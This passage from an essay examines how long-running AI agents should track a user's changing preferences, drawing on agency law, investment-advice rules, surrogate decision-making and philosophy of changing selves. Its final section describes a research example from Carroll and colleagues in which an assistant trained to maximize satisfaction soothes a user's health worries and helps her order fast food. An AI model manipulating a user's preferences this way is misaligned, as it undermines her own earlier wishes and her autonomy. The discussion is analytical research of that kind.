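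They also tested five leading models on simulated shoppers who began with incomplete preferences. No model got the shopper to the right product more than 56% of the time. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when given the full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% after five rounds of conversation with a shopper who had to work them out.

Asking Maya to choose between two real flights is better than asking her "How much is an hour worth to you?", but the flights she sees will also shape her answer. If the agent shows her a 320-dollar direct flight beside a 200-dollar connection, she may conclude that saving five hours is worth 120 dollars. The same direct flight could look like a bargain beside a 900-dollar business-class seat. The agent should ask again sooner about an answer she formed on the spot than about one she has held for years. Saracay and colleagues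 don't model this, because their simulated shoppers never revise their preferences.

### Wording the question

Survey researchers have long had to decide whether to remind people of their previous answer when they ask again. People who aren't reminded tend to report changes that never happened, because they misremember or describe the same situation differently. But a reminder may lead them to agree with their previous answer out of convenience.

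*Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016) tested several wordings in Britain and Germany and checked some of the German answers against government records of jobs and benefits. Every wording that reminded people of their earlier answer lowered the amount of change they reported. The paper recommends "Is that still the case?" over "Has that changed?", which in the British surveys led more people to say yes and then repeat the previous year's answer. But all the German wordings, including the one without a reminder, matched the records about equally well overall. The reminders helped mainly when a person's situation had stayed the same.

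A reminder can also preserve a mistake. Jäckle and Eckman cite two other surveys that accidentally showed some people a wrong previous answer, and most didn't correct it. The agent should therefore tell Maya whether she stated a preference herself or the agent inferred it from her behavior. These surveys covered facts, and a preference may be even easier to confirm by mistake, because Maya has no payslip to check it against.

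A review question for her second year might read:

> "On the first afternoon, you told me you prefer cheap flights to quick ones. I've used that rule for 20 trips to your client. Since then you've had a baby, and last month you swapped my booking for a direct flight. Is the rule still right? Next month's direct flight costs $320 and takes 3 hours, while the one with a connection costs $200 and takes 8. I'll apply your answer to the monthly trips from now on, but I'll ask separately about the family holiday. You can also choose for this trip only, or tell me you're not sure yet."

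A bare request to confirm, such as "You prefer cheap flights. Confirm?", gives Maya no reason to think the rule might be out of date, doesn't tell her what she gives up by keeping it, and doesn't let her say that her preference has changed only temporarily. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rule is outdated, and that Maya always confirms it if it still holds. If she barely reads the request and would also confirm an outdated rule 80% of the time, her confirmation lowers the chance only to 35%. If the fuller question reduces that 80% to 20%, her confirmation lowers the chance to 12%. The 80% and 20% are assumptions, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of question on real preferences over years.

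Mentioning the baby could lead Maya toward the answer the agent expects. Jäckle and Eckman found no sign that asking about change made people think more about change, but their questions didn't suggest a reason for the change. The agent can reduce the risk by naming only events that bear on the rule and by offering both flights on equal terms. The longer question also takes more effort to read, so the agent should save it for costly preferences like the flight rule and put the coffee preference in a short list at the next joint review.

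## What rules bind people who act for others for years?

If Maya had hired a person to handle her travel and spending, that person would also work from instructions that could go out of date. Agency law has a test for whether such instructions still apply. Other rules cover people who act for someone who can no longer answer questions, and firms that manage other people's money.

### Old instructions

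US courts often turn to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law by judges, scholars and practicing lawyers. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action," the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to act that way. The belief must fit what the principal has said or done.

An instruction is evidence of what the principal wants, and it can stop applying even if nobody revokes it. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer agree. The word "should" means that an agent can't keep the authority by overlooking an obvious change. In the STALE test, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized that a fact was outdated but still complied with requests that assumed it. A human agent who did the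 same could be acting without authority.

An agent that loses authority to do one thing doesn't automatically gain authority to do another. Suppose Maya's messages after the birth make it plain that she wouldn't accept another eight-hour journey. The agent then has to stop booking connections. But under section 3.01, authority to do something else also requires some sign from Maya, in words or conduct, and she may never have agreed to pay 120 dollars more for a direct flight. A theory about what new mothers want doesn't count as a sign from her. Unless her original permission was broad enough to cover both flights, the agent has to ask.

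However, this test from agency law sets the point at which an agent must stop, and it is often worth asking the principal well before then. A 17.5% chance that Maya's preference had changed was enough to justify asking her about flights, but it was hardly enough to conclude that she would no longer agree to cheap ones.

Maya can also revoke the authority herself at any time, whatever she agreed to earlier, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The exceptions mainly concern powers that secure a debt or another duty, or certain shareholder votes. But if the airline still reasonably believes that the agent acts for her, the agent has "apparent authority," and Maya may have to pay for a ticket she no longer wanted. So besides updating its record of her preferences, the agent has to cancel renewals and withdraw the stored payment details that let other companies go on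 charging her.

Agency law is strict about consent when an agent's interests conflict with the principal's, as when a travel agent takes a commission from an airline. Under section 8.06, the principal's consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly, and disclosed every material fact that the agent knew or should have known would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. This is a good standard for a routine question about Maya's flights too, though the law doesn't require it there. "You prefer cheap flights. Confirm?" would fail the standard because it leaves out the baby and the price difference.

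### When nobody can ask the principal

An ordinary agent's authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal's loss of capacity to make the decision is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. This makes ordinary agency a poor arrangement for someone who develops dementia. People who want the authority to continue can say so in a written power of attorney. Many US states have adopted a model law on these documents, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* is one state's version. It mainly concerns money and property. In England and Wales, a single law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, also covers care and medical treatment.

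| | Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 114 | Mental Capacity Act, section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The principal's reasonable expectations, as far as the agent actually knows them | The person's best interests, considering all relevant circumstances |
| If the wishes are unknown | The principal's best interest | The same test applies |
| Earlier wishes | Count if they show what the principal expected | The decision-maker must consider them, especially written statements |
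| Present wishes and feelings | No separate rule | The decision-maker must consider them and encourage the person to take part |

The American test is closer to "substituted judgment," which means deciding as the person would have decided. The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe the English test as an objective judgment rather than substituted judgment. According to the notes, no listed factor has automatic priority, although a well-considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight.

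Suppose Maya has a brain injury and can no longer make financial decisions. Her brother, who holds her power of attorney, knows that she always chose cheap connecting flights, but changing planes now frightens her. In England, he would have to consider both her fear and her old habit. Under the American test, he would start from what she expected of him, though he could argue that she would reasonably have expected him to spare her the fear. The two tests will often lead to the same choice, but they give different answers when a person's earlier and present wishes conflict more deeply, as in the dispute over advance directives.

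The American phrase "actually known" is also hard to apply to an AI agent. Maya's brother knows what she told him, but an agent may have only a 70% estimate, based on a few purchases, that she prefers something. That hardly counts as a known expectation. If someone else has to take over Maya's affairs, the agent's record will help them only if it separates what she said from what the agent inferred.

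Several parts of the English law would be useful even while Maya is well. An unwise decision doesn't show that a person lacks capacity, so the agent shouldn't treat her eleven-hour train journey as a sign that something is wrong with her. Capacity also depends on the decision and the time. A decision-maker has to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, because some decisions can wait, as the family holiday may during Maya's illness.

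The explanatory notes also call for consultation when a series of minor decisions adds up to a significant one. This would cover small repeated losses, which never reach a threshold based on the stakes of a single act. An agent could total the effects of a rule over a year. A grocery preference that costs Maya 8 dollars a week looks trivial at each order but comes to 416 dollars a year, which is enough to ask her about.

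Neither law makes a power of attorney expire merely because it is old, though under the Uniform Act the document can set an end date. A time limit would be dangerous because the authority could lapse when the principal was too ill to renew it. Certain events do end a spouse's authority, unless the document says otherwise. Under the Uniform Act it ends when either partner files for divorce, and under the English law it ends when the marriage does. Nobody has to prove that the principal lost trust in the spouse. Maya could set a similar rule that ends her agent's authority over the joint account if she and her partner separate.

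### Annual and quarterly reviews

A client who lets a manager trade without approving each purchase has given that manager standing authority over money. Rule 3a-4, listed in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Status of investment advisory programs*, sets the most precise US schedule for keeping that authority current. A firm that manages many small accounts in much the same way may in effect be running a mutual fund, which would bring heavier regulation as an investment company. Firms can avoid that classification by following the rule and treating each client individually. The rule is optional, and a firm that doesn't follow it isn't automatically an investment company.

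| When | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| When the account opens | Asks about the client's finances and objectives, and lets the client set reasonable restrictions |
| At least every three months | Sends a written notice asking the client to report any changes, and a statement of all activity in the account |
| At least once a year | Contacts the client to find out whether finances or objectives have changed, and whether the client wants new restrictions |
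| Throughout | Keeps staff who know the account reasonably available for questions |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted the rule in 1997. Some firms had objected that the annual contact duplicated the quarterly notice. The SEC answered in *Status of Investment Advisory Programs under the Investment Company Act of 1940* that the notice only informs the client, whereas the annual contact is an active attempt to get information. An AI agent needs to make the same distinction. A line at the bottom of Maya's monthly summary ("Tell me if anything has changed") cannot replace asking her a question, because it leaves her to notice the change and report it.

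The yearly interval falls between the five months and 17 months worked out earlier for Maya's flights and coffee, but it is a minimum for whole accounts. A firm can still rely on the rule if it has tried all reasonable means of reaching a client and got no answer. That protects the firm from losing its legal status because a client ignores email, but it doesn't make the old information more reliable. If Maya ignores a review, her agent could keep ordering groceries but hold off on booking a non-refundable holiday until she replies.

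The SEC also considered programs in which the client formally approves each trade. It noted that if the client follows every recommendation, the firm may really be the one deciding. Similarly, if Maya accepts almost every proposal, her agent may be the one deciding, so it should hold reviews as though it were acting alone.

Delegated Regulation 2017/565 sets detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Article 54 requires firms that have continuing relationships with clients to keep adequate, up-to-date information about them. A firm that provides periodic suitability assessments must review its recommendations at least once a year, and more often where the client's risk profile or the type of investment calls for it. Under Article 60, portfolio managers normally send statements every three months.

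*Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains what firms should ask clients. A new child or a change in job security may affect what suits a client, so the assessment should cover both. Questions should be clear and neutral, and their layout shouldn't steer the answer. Firms also ask whether the client has sustainability preferences and, if so, what kind. Rule 3a-4 has no such question, so a client who has come to object to oil companies could report unchanged finances and objectives without being asked about the objection. An agent that asked Maya only about price and time could miss her belief about flying in the same way.

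ESMA also warns firms against giving the impression that clients decide for themselves whether an investment is suitable. Firms shouldn't make a client confirm its suitability, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce their responsibility. The same rule would be valuable for AI agents, because a company could otherwise answer complaints about an outdated preference by pointing to a button the user once pressed. ESMA also says questionnaires generally shouldn't let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances, but this guideline suits Maya less well. She can look up her income, but if she doesn't yet know what an hour at home is worth to her, she may make up an answer to a compulsory question.

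### How automated advisers comply

Robo-advisers are the closest existing match to Maya's agent. The SEC (2017) describes them as registered investment advisers that use algorithms to provide advice online, often with limited human interaction. They can automate much of the schedule. Under the 1997 release, an emailed questionnaire already counted as annual contact if it asked the client to supply or update the relevant information. Advisers could also use computer models to manage accounts, but they still had to give each client suitable advice.

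The requirement that staff who know the account be available for questions is harder to automate. In its 2017 guidance, the SEC reminded robo-advisers of Rule 3a-4 but didn't explain how to meet it, as the National Law Review noted. ESMA asks robo-advisers to tell clients exactly how much humans are involved, whether a client can reach one, and how and when the firm will update the client's information. A consumer agent could easily explain its own schedule for updates. On the first afternoon, it could tell Maya that it will ask about flights every five months and about coffee about once a year.

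Compliance has been patchy. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2021) reported that nearly all the robo-advisers examined in an SEC review received deficiency letters, most often for problems in areas including compliance programs and portfolio management. Those areas cover much more than client contact, so the letters don't show that firms skipped their annual reviews, but they suggest that someone needs to check whether firms carry out their duties.

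### How well close relatives predict a patient's wishes

Powers of attorney and medical practice often rely on people who have known the patient for decades. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies to test how much that knowledge helps. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and a relative or other surrogate tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

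Some of the errors may come from the patients. Treatment preferences fluctuate with health and mood, and if a patient departs from their settled view in 15% of answers, a relative who knows that view perfectly will still score only 85% on yes-or-no questions. That leaves 17 points unexplained. Choices about hypothetical illnesses are also unusually hard to predict, because most relatives have never seen the patient face anything similar, so Maya's partner would probably be more accurate about her choice of restaurants.

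Written instructions don't seem to help surrogates predict what patients want. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomized trial with 401 patients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates read a directive the patient had completed, and some also discussed it with the patient. Neither the directive nor the discussion made their predictions significantly more accurate. In some pairs, however, the discussion left people feeling that the surrogate understood the patient better. Maya could develop the same false confidence in an AI agent if she spent an hour talking through her values with it and then stopped checking its decisions.

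These results suggest that five years of shared history is not a good reason for the agent to ask less. The agent will have far more records of Maya's purchases than her partner has, but hardly any that show what she would want in a first serious illness or a move abroad. In such cases it should ask her if it can, even if it has predicted her grocery choices well.

### Permissions with an end date

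Software can withdraw authority automatically, without anyone noticing that the principal has changed. The Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents that Google announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records, called mandates, of what a user has authorized. In the version Google first published, a user who wouldn't be present for a purchase signed an "intent mandate" in advance. The mandate described what the agent could buy and when it expired, after which the agent needed a new one.

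If Maya signs a 30-day mandate for travel and turns against flying on the tenth day, the mandate can authorize unwanted flights for at most another 20 days. A five-year mandate could authorize them for years. But with 30-day mandates, Maya has to sign twelve a year, and people who frequently approve things tend to stop reading them. Some authority also shouldn't lapse abruptly. If the agent pays the nursery fees and a renewal is missed, the child could lose their place. For payments like that, the agent should warn Maya well before the end date, and she could choose in advance to let a few essential bills continue.

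When a mandate expires, the preference behind it also remains in place. Suppose the agent drafts each new mandate from its stored rule, "cheap over quick," and Maya signs without thinking about it. Her permission is now a day old, but it rests on a preference from the first afternoon. Permissions with an end date therefore also need a review date for the preferences the agent uses to draft them.

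In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues draw a related distinction between what a stored item is (evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment the agent can carry out) and which user, task, tool, period or group it applies to. "Cheap over quick" might be a preference for work trips while Maya pays her own fares. Stored with those limits, it would have stopped applying when her employer began to refund the fares, and it would never have applied to the family holiday. Ding and colleagues also want deletions to spread to whatever the agent derived from the deleted item. If Maya drops the rule but a summary still describes her as a "budget traveler," the agent may reconstruct the rule from the summary.

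Ordinary tests give developers little reason to build such limits, since an agent can score well by recalling a preference and giving a good answer. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a pilot test that also scores how an agent changes its stored records and recovers from errors in them. STALE and PairPref already reward models for setting aside an outdated belief or a preference that doesn't fit the situation. An agent with standing authority also needs a test in which the right response is to do nothing because its permission has expired.

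### What carries over to an AI agent

Maya's AI agent isn't legally her agent, because agency requires two persons and the agent's consent to act. A model statute uses the phrase "electronic agent" for computer programs, but in a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) calls the phrase "oxymoronic" by the standards of that law. In England and Wales, only an adult or, for property matters, a trust corporation can hold a lasting power of attorney. Maya therefore can't appoint the software to look after her affairs if she loses capacity, though her brother could use it to pay her bills while he remained responsible for the decisions.

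Many of the rules would still work as design requirements, because an agent doesn't need legal status to follow them. Software can check an instruction against current evidence, stop when Maya revokes it, disclose the information it has when requesting consent, and contact her on a schedule. It may do some of this better than people. Under the Uniform Act, a human agent has to keep a record of receipts and payments, and generally has 30 days to respond when the principal asks for it. An AI agent could immediately show Maya every purchase and the preference that led to it.

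The duty of loyalty is harder to transfer. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and, without the principal's informed consent, may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work. Software can't keep a commission, but the company that runs it may earn one on Maya's flights. A rule that applied only to the software's behavior would not cover that commission, so the duty has to fall on the company. Robo-advisers are a precedent, since the registered firm owes the duties however much of the work it automates. Most household decisions have no comparable licensing system, so if the software buys the wrong flights for a year, Maya's remedy may depend on consumer law and the terms she accepted.

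Other duties assume that somebody can be with the principal. Under the English law, a decision-maker has to help the person take part in the decision and, where practical and appropriate, consult their carers and others interested in their welfare. Maya's brother can sit beside her and see that the airport frightens her, even if she can't explain it. An agent that knows her only through bookings and messages would see only that she had stopped replying. While she is well, Maya should therefore name someone for the agent to contact if she stops replying, and decide which payments it may continue until that person answers.

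## Whose wishes count when earlier and later preferences conflict?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. Under agency law she could revoke the first instruction at any time, but she gave it because she expected to change her mind.

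The assistant could follow Alice's current wishes, hold her to what she said earlier, weigh her wishes from different times against each other, or work out what she would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues turn similar positions into formal objectives for AI systems and find flaws in all of them.

### Obeying the present self

The present Alice will eat the food and live with its effects. Obeying her also spares the assistant from judging which Alice is the real one. Parfit (1973) notes in *Later selves and moral principles* that most people accept a similar general rule, under which someone of sound mind can always release others from a commitment made to them.

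The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a person's past values should count for nothing. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues against him with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own hobbies to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going. If she goes because of her grandmother's wish, few people would call that a mistake. Pettigrew thinks people can treat their own earlier selves the same way, as in the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and her schoolwork has now earned her a place to study physics. Pettigrew says she could reasonably give her old ambition some weight when friends invite her to join a band.

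The example shows that Blandine may give weight to her past wishes, but not that an agent may do so for her after she has told it to stop. Obeying a person's present wish is harder to defend when that wish will be gone by morning, as Alice's may be.

### Letting the earlier self bind the later one

A Ulysses contract is an instruction to ignore one's own later requests. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. Ethicists have proposed similar contracts for people with recurrent mental illness, who would agree while well to treatment they expect to refuse during a relapse.

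In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) uses a smaller temptation to explain the case for binding one's later self. At one o'clock he would like five minutes on social media, but would rather have none than thirty. He knows that by five past he will want to stay on, and that by half past he will wish he had stopped. If he can't bind himself, the sensible choice is to stay off altogether. An app that logs him out after five minutes gives him almost exactly what he wanted. It goes against his wishes for only a short time, and he approves of the limit both before and after.

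Binding is much harder to justify if the person never returns to the earlier view. Some decision theorists recommend "resolute choice," which means picking the plan that best fits one's present preferences and then following it exactly. Pettigrew objects that someone who made such a plan for a whole life could never act on a new preference. Binding also removes options that the later self would have chosen, which many philosophers regard as a loss of autonomy.

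Parfit's best-known example concerns a lasting change. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

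Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgment, but nothing impairs the Russian's judgment. Parfit argues that if the Russian's wife is still bound, it's because she made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged husband is in some sense a later self who can't release her from it. This argument rests on Parfit's view that personal identity consists largely of memories, intentions and character traits, which connect the parts of a life more or less strongly.

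Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses that view to challenge the example. On Parfit's principles, people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too after about twenty years, so her own promise should bind her less.

The example is also persuasive partly because many readers favor the cause. If a young conservative instead made his wife promise to keep the estate in the family even if he became a socialist, the structure would be the same, but many people who want the first wife to refuse would want the second to give in. An agent that followed this intuition would be choosing between Maya's earlier and later selves according to whose values it preferred.

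### Weighing all the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are their selves at different times. Whichever self is making a decision should choose the option with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + …]

Here P(s) is the present self's probability for each way things might turn out, each U is how much one self values the result of option a in that case, and each α is that self's weight, with the weights adding up to one. Only the present self's probabilities count, because they should already reflect whatever the earlier selves knew about the facts. The present self's values don't already reflect the earlier selves' values in that way, so Pettigrew averages the different selves' values.

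Suppose in her fifth year, Maya has enough airline points for a family holiday on a distant coast. She put up with years of tedious connections partly to collect them. The train there takes two days, and she would have to pay for it and stay somewhere cheaper. The table scores both holidays out of ten. The last column gives the agent's guess at how likely her commitment about flying is to soften.

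| Holiday | Maya before her commitment | Maya now | Maya in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly with the points | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Take the train | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The result depends on the weights.

| Weight of earlier, present and future Maya | Fly | Train | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.0 | 5.7 | Fly |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | Train |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.6 | Train |
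| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 | Fly |

If the earlier and future Mayas share the remaining weight equally, the train is the better choice when the present Maya has more than about 36%. Pettigrew argues that an earlier self can gain weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present one, as Maya did on those connecting flights. He also argues that a self should usually get more weight if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present self, and more again if its values are similar. The earlier Maya therefore gains weight for her sacrifices and loses weight for her values, but the theory doesn't specify how much.

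Burri's main criticism in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) is that Pettigrew's theory can support almost any choice, because rationality requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to one. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando could commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, though he knows he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew gives extra weight to the present self and concludes that Fernando should commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should lock in the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to favor Fernanda's later values because they are morally better, but that moral judgment comes from outside the theory.

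The scores are also a problem, because they have to be on one scale. If the agent doubled the earlier Maya's scores and kept the weights at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, flying would win by 8.5 to 7.1. The agent can tell from her old bookings which flights she preferred, but not whether she cared twice as much then as she does now.

The result can also depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. He then splits the first outcome by whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert, and lets the parent's preferences shift on finding out. With equal weights, adopting then scores 0, so not adopting scores higher. Pettigrew believes he can answer this objection. But if an agent made the calculation for Maya, it would choose the weights, the scale and the level of detail, and she would see only the resulting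 booking.

### Asking what the person would endorse

Alice may want a burger and also wish that she didn't. Philosophers call this wish a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Pettigrew credits the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit with the proposal that such preferences should settle conflicts between present and future wants. Under this proposal, if Alice wishes she didn't crave fast food even while she is craving it, her own wish gives the assistant authority to refuse.

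Asking which preferences a person endorses helps less when their higher-order preferences change as well. Pettigrew has long wondered whether to adopt a child. At present he would rather be someone who puts his friends first, but as a parent he would be glad to be someone who puts the child first. It is also unclear when the endorsement has to occur. If people only have to endorse their preferences while they have them, a contented addict's preferences would count. If they must have endorsed them beforehand, the preferences of many new parents would be excluded.

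Nobody can check an agent's prediction of what an ideally reflective Maya would endorse, so the agent could attribute almost anything to her. Even close relatives often mispredict which treatments a patient would choose, and in those cases researchers can at least check the predictions. It would be safer to ask the actual Maya when she has time to think.

### Margo's directive

The conflict is sharpest in medicine. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the story of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia.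 In his hypothetical, she now needs that treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) distinguished between considering such a person as she is now and considering her life as a whole. He took the second view, and in a later book he concluded that doctors should follow the directive. He rejected the idea that we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best, since we let people smoke even though smokers often don't know theirs. On his account, autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives according to their own character. Margo no longer has that capacity, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the last decision she made with it. Philosophers call this "precedent autonomy."

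Dworkin also argued that following the directive is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences such as painting, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about, whether or not one experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates critical interests with a sailor who wants his wooden boat to survive. Looking after the boat still serves his interest after he dies. An adult's childhood wish to enjoy playing with dolls, however, was experiential, and nobody can satisfy it now. For Dworkin, Margo's interest in avoiding a life she found degrading is critical, and it remains hers even though she has forgotten it.

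Law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that a decision made today can affect only Margo's present and future. She also questioned whether a patient whose psychology has changed so much is still the person who signed, though Dworkin thought personal identity survives dementia. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she bases limits on directives partly on the weaknesses of advance decisions and partly on society's duties to people with disabilities.

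Later replies mostly dispute how much capacity Margo needs for her present wishes to count. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as family ties, even if they need help to act on those values. Seana Shiffrin requires less capacity and would protect a patient's ability to control her experiences through her own choices. Jeff McMahan sides with the earlier self, partly because she lived the longer and more unified part of the life.

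Carter objects to Dworkin's ideal of a life with one coherent character. At eighteen she sang in a band and was certain that her life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career, a belief she later dropped without regret. She thinks decision-makers should look for what Margo authentically prefers, using Margo's present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions, and she would overrule the directive when the treatment is painless. A defender of Dworkin could answer that dementia alters the mind, and that nobody would want to be held to values they expressed under a hallucinogenic drug. Carter considers this reply herself, and the dispute then depends on what makes a value someone's own.

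Even Dworkin's argument doesn't justify the assistant overruling Alice. He gives the earlier self authority only after a profound loss of capacity, and says that losing the ability to make complicated medical decisions isn't enough. Alice understands what she is asking for when she asks for a burger. If her earlier instruction still binds her, it must be for another reason, such as temptation.

### Changes that nobody can assess beforehand

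Before her child is born, Maya might tell the agent, "Put me back on the monthly trips after eight weeks, even if I say I'm not ready." This resembles a Ulysses contract, but someone who signs one for a recurrent illness already knows what a relapse is like, while Maya has never been a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" for an experience, such as becoming a parent, that changes core parts of who someone is, including some of their values. She argues that people can't adequately predict these changes in themselves. Ullmann-Margalit calls a choice that may lead to such an experience a "big decision." Maya's instruction records how she hoped to feel, so the agent should ask her again after the birth.

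The later self's approval may not settle the matter, even though she has been through the experience, because the change itself may have produced that approval. Pettigrew (2022) credits this worry to Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and illustrates it by imagining a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad the government did it. His gladness is sincere, but it doesn't show that the government respected his autonomy.

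Predicted gladness is a poor guide to ordinary choices as well. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, and knows that he will get absorbed in whichever he reads and be glad he chose it. That can't be a reason to pick the thriller if he would be equally glad to have read the romance. He should choose the romance because he would much rather read it now.

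### Preferences that shrink to fit

Some later preferences look settled only because better options are missing. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences and compared them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. After months of illness, Maya might calmly say for weeks that she never much liked evenings out, and believe it.

Pettigrew's formula can favor this kind of adjustment if it gives every self equal weight. Suppose someone's past and present selves both give an oppressive society a score of 2. She could improve the society through activism, so that her past, present and future selves would all score it 4. Or she could do nothing and come to like things as they are, so that her future self would score the society 9. With equal weights, adjusting averages 4.3 and activism averages 4. Pettigrew finds that result intolerable, which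 is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves whose values are far from the present self's.

The agent can offer an option again to test whether the person stopped wanting it only because it was out of reach. If Maya is well again, has a free evening and still turns down dinner with friends, her preference has probably changed. If she goes and enjoys it, she had lost interest because her illness kept her from going. The agent would never find out if it had stopped suggesting restaurants. But a preference isn't suspect just because it followed hardship, since illness can also teach people what matters to them.

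### Temptation or a change of mind

Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preference. Pettigrew thinks this leaves out the inner conflict. In his view, tempted people keep their values but act on something else, such as a craving or a surge of fear. He compares two lifelong atheists who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill asks in terror during his last minutes, and Pettigrew suspects his values haven't changed. Brenda converted during a trip to the Vatican, when she expected to live many more years, and then was in a car accident on the way home. Her request reflects what she now believes, so it is at least permissible for her to call the priest.

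Philosophers and clinicians use several signs to tell such cases apart. Suppose Alice asks for the burger late one evening after a bad day and has regretted similar orders before. Maya, by contrast, has taken trains for four months.

| Sign | Alice's burger | Maya's commitment about flying |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The wish has usually gone by morning | It has lasted through several trips |
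| Reasons given | "I just want it" | Flying harms the climate |
| Capacity | She understands the choice | She understands the choice |
| Endorsement in calm moments | On Sundays she plans healthy meals | She says the same when she has no trip to book |

Both women have capacity, so their reasons are more useful for telling the two cases apart. Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it by three features, and Maya's commitment has all of them. Maya thinks she is right about flying, she would think less of herself for ignoring her commitment, and it matters to her even if she never sees the benefit. Alice wants the taste of the burger, so her wish has none of these features. But people needn't give their agent a reason for every change in preference, and a new liking for window seats can be real without one.

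The same request from Alice could also reflect a change of mind. Suppose she makes it on a Sunday morning, explains that her doctor has lifted the restrictions, and has been saying for weeks that the diet makes her miserable. The assistant should then treat her first instruction as out of date.

When the assistant can't tell whether Alice has really changed her mind or is only tempted, a short delay can help, provided that she agreed to it in advance. Suppose four out of five of her late-night requests come from temptation, and she would repeat 10% of those in the morning, compared with 95% of requests that reflect a real change. If she repeats a request in the morning, the probability that it reflects a real change rises from 20% to about 70%. If the assistant has misjudged her, a delay also does her much less harm than a flat refusal.

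In middle age, the Russian is of sound mind, can give reasons for his new views, and has held them for years. These signs show that he has truly changed, but they don't settle whether his wife should keep her promise. Maya could put her agent in the wife's position by telling it never to book her a flight where a train will do, even if she begs. The agent could agree to wait a day and ask again, which would protect her commitment on a night when she is tired and the train takes eleven hours. If it agreed never to give in, it would have to put her present wishes above any she forms later.

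## Why might an agent reshape the preferences it tracks?

An assistant could also resolve the conflict between Alice's earlier and later wishes by changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it does that and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

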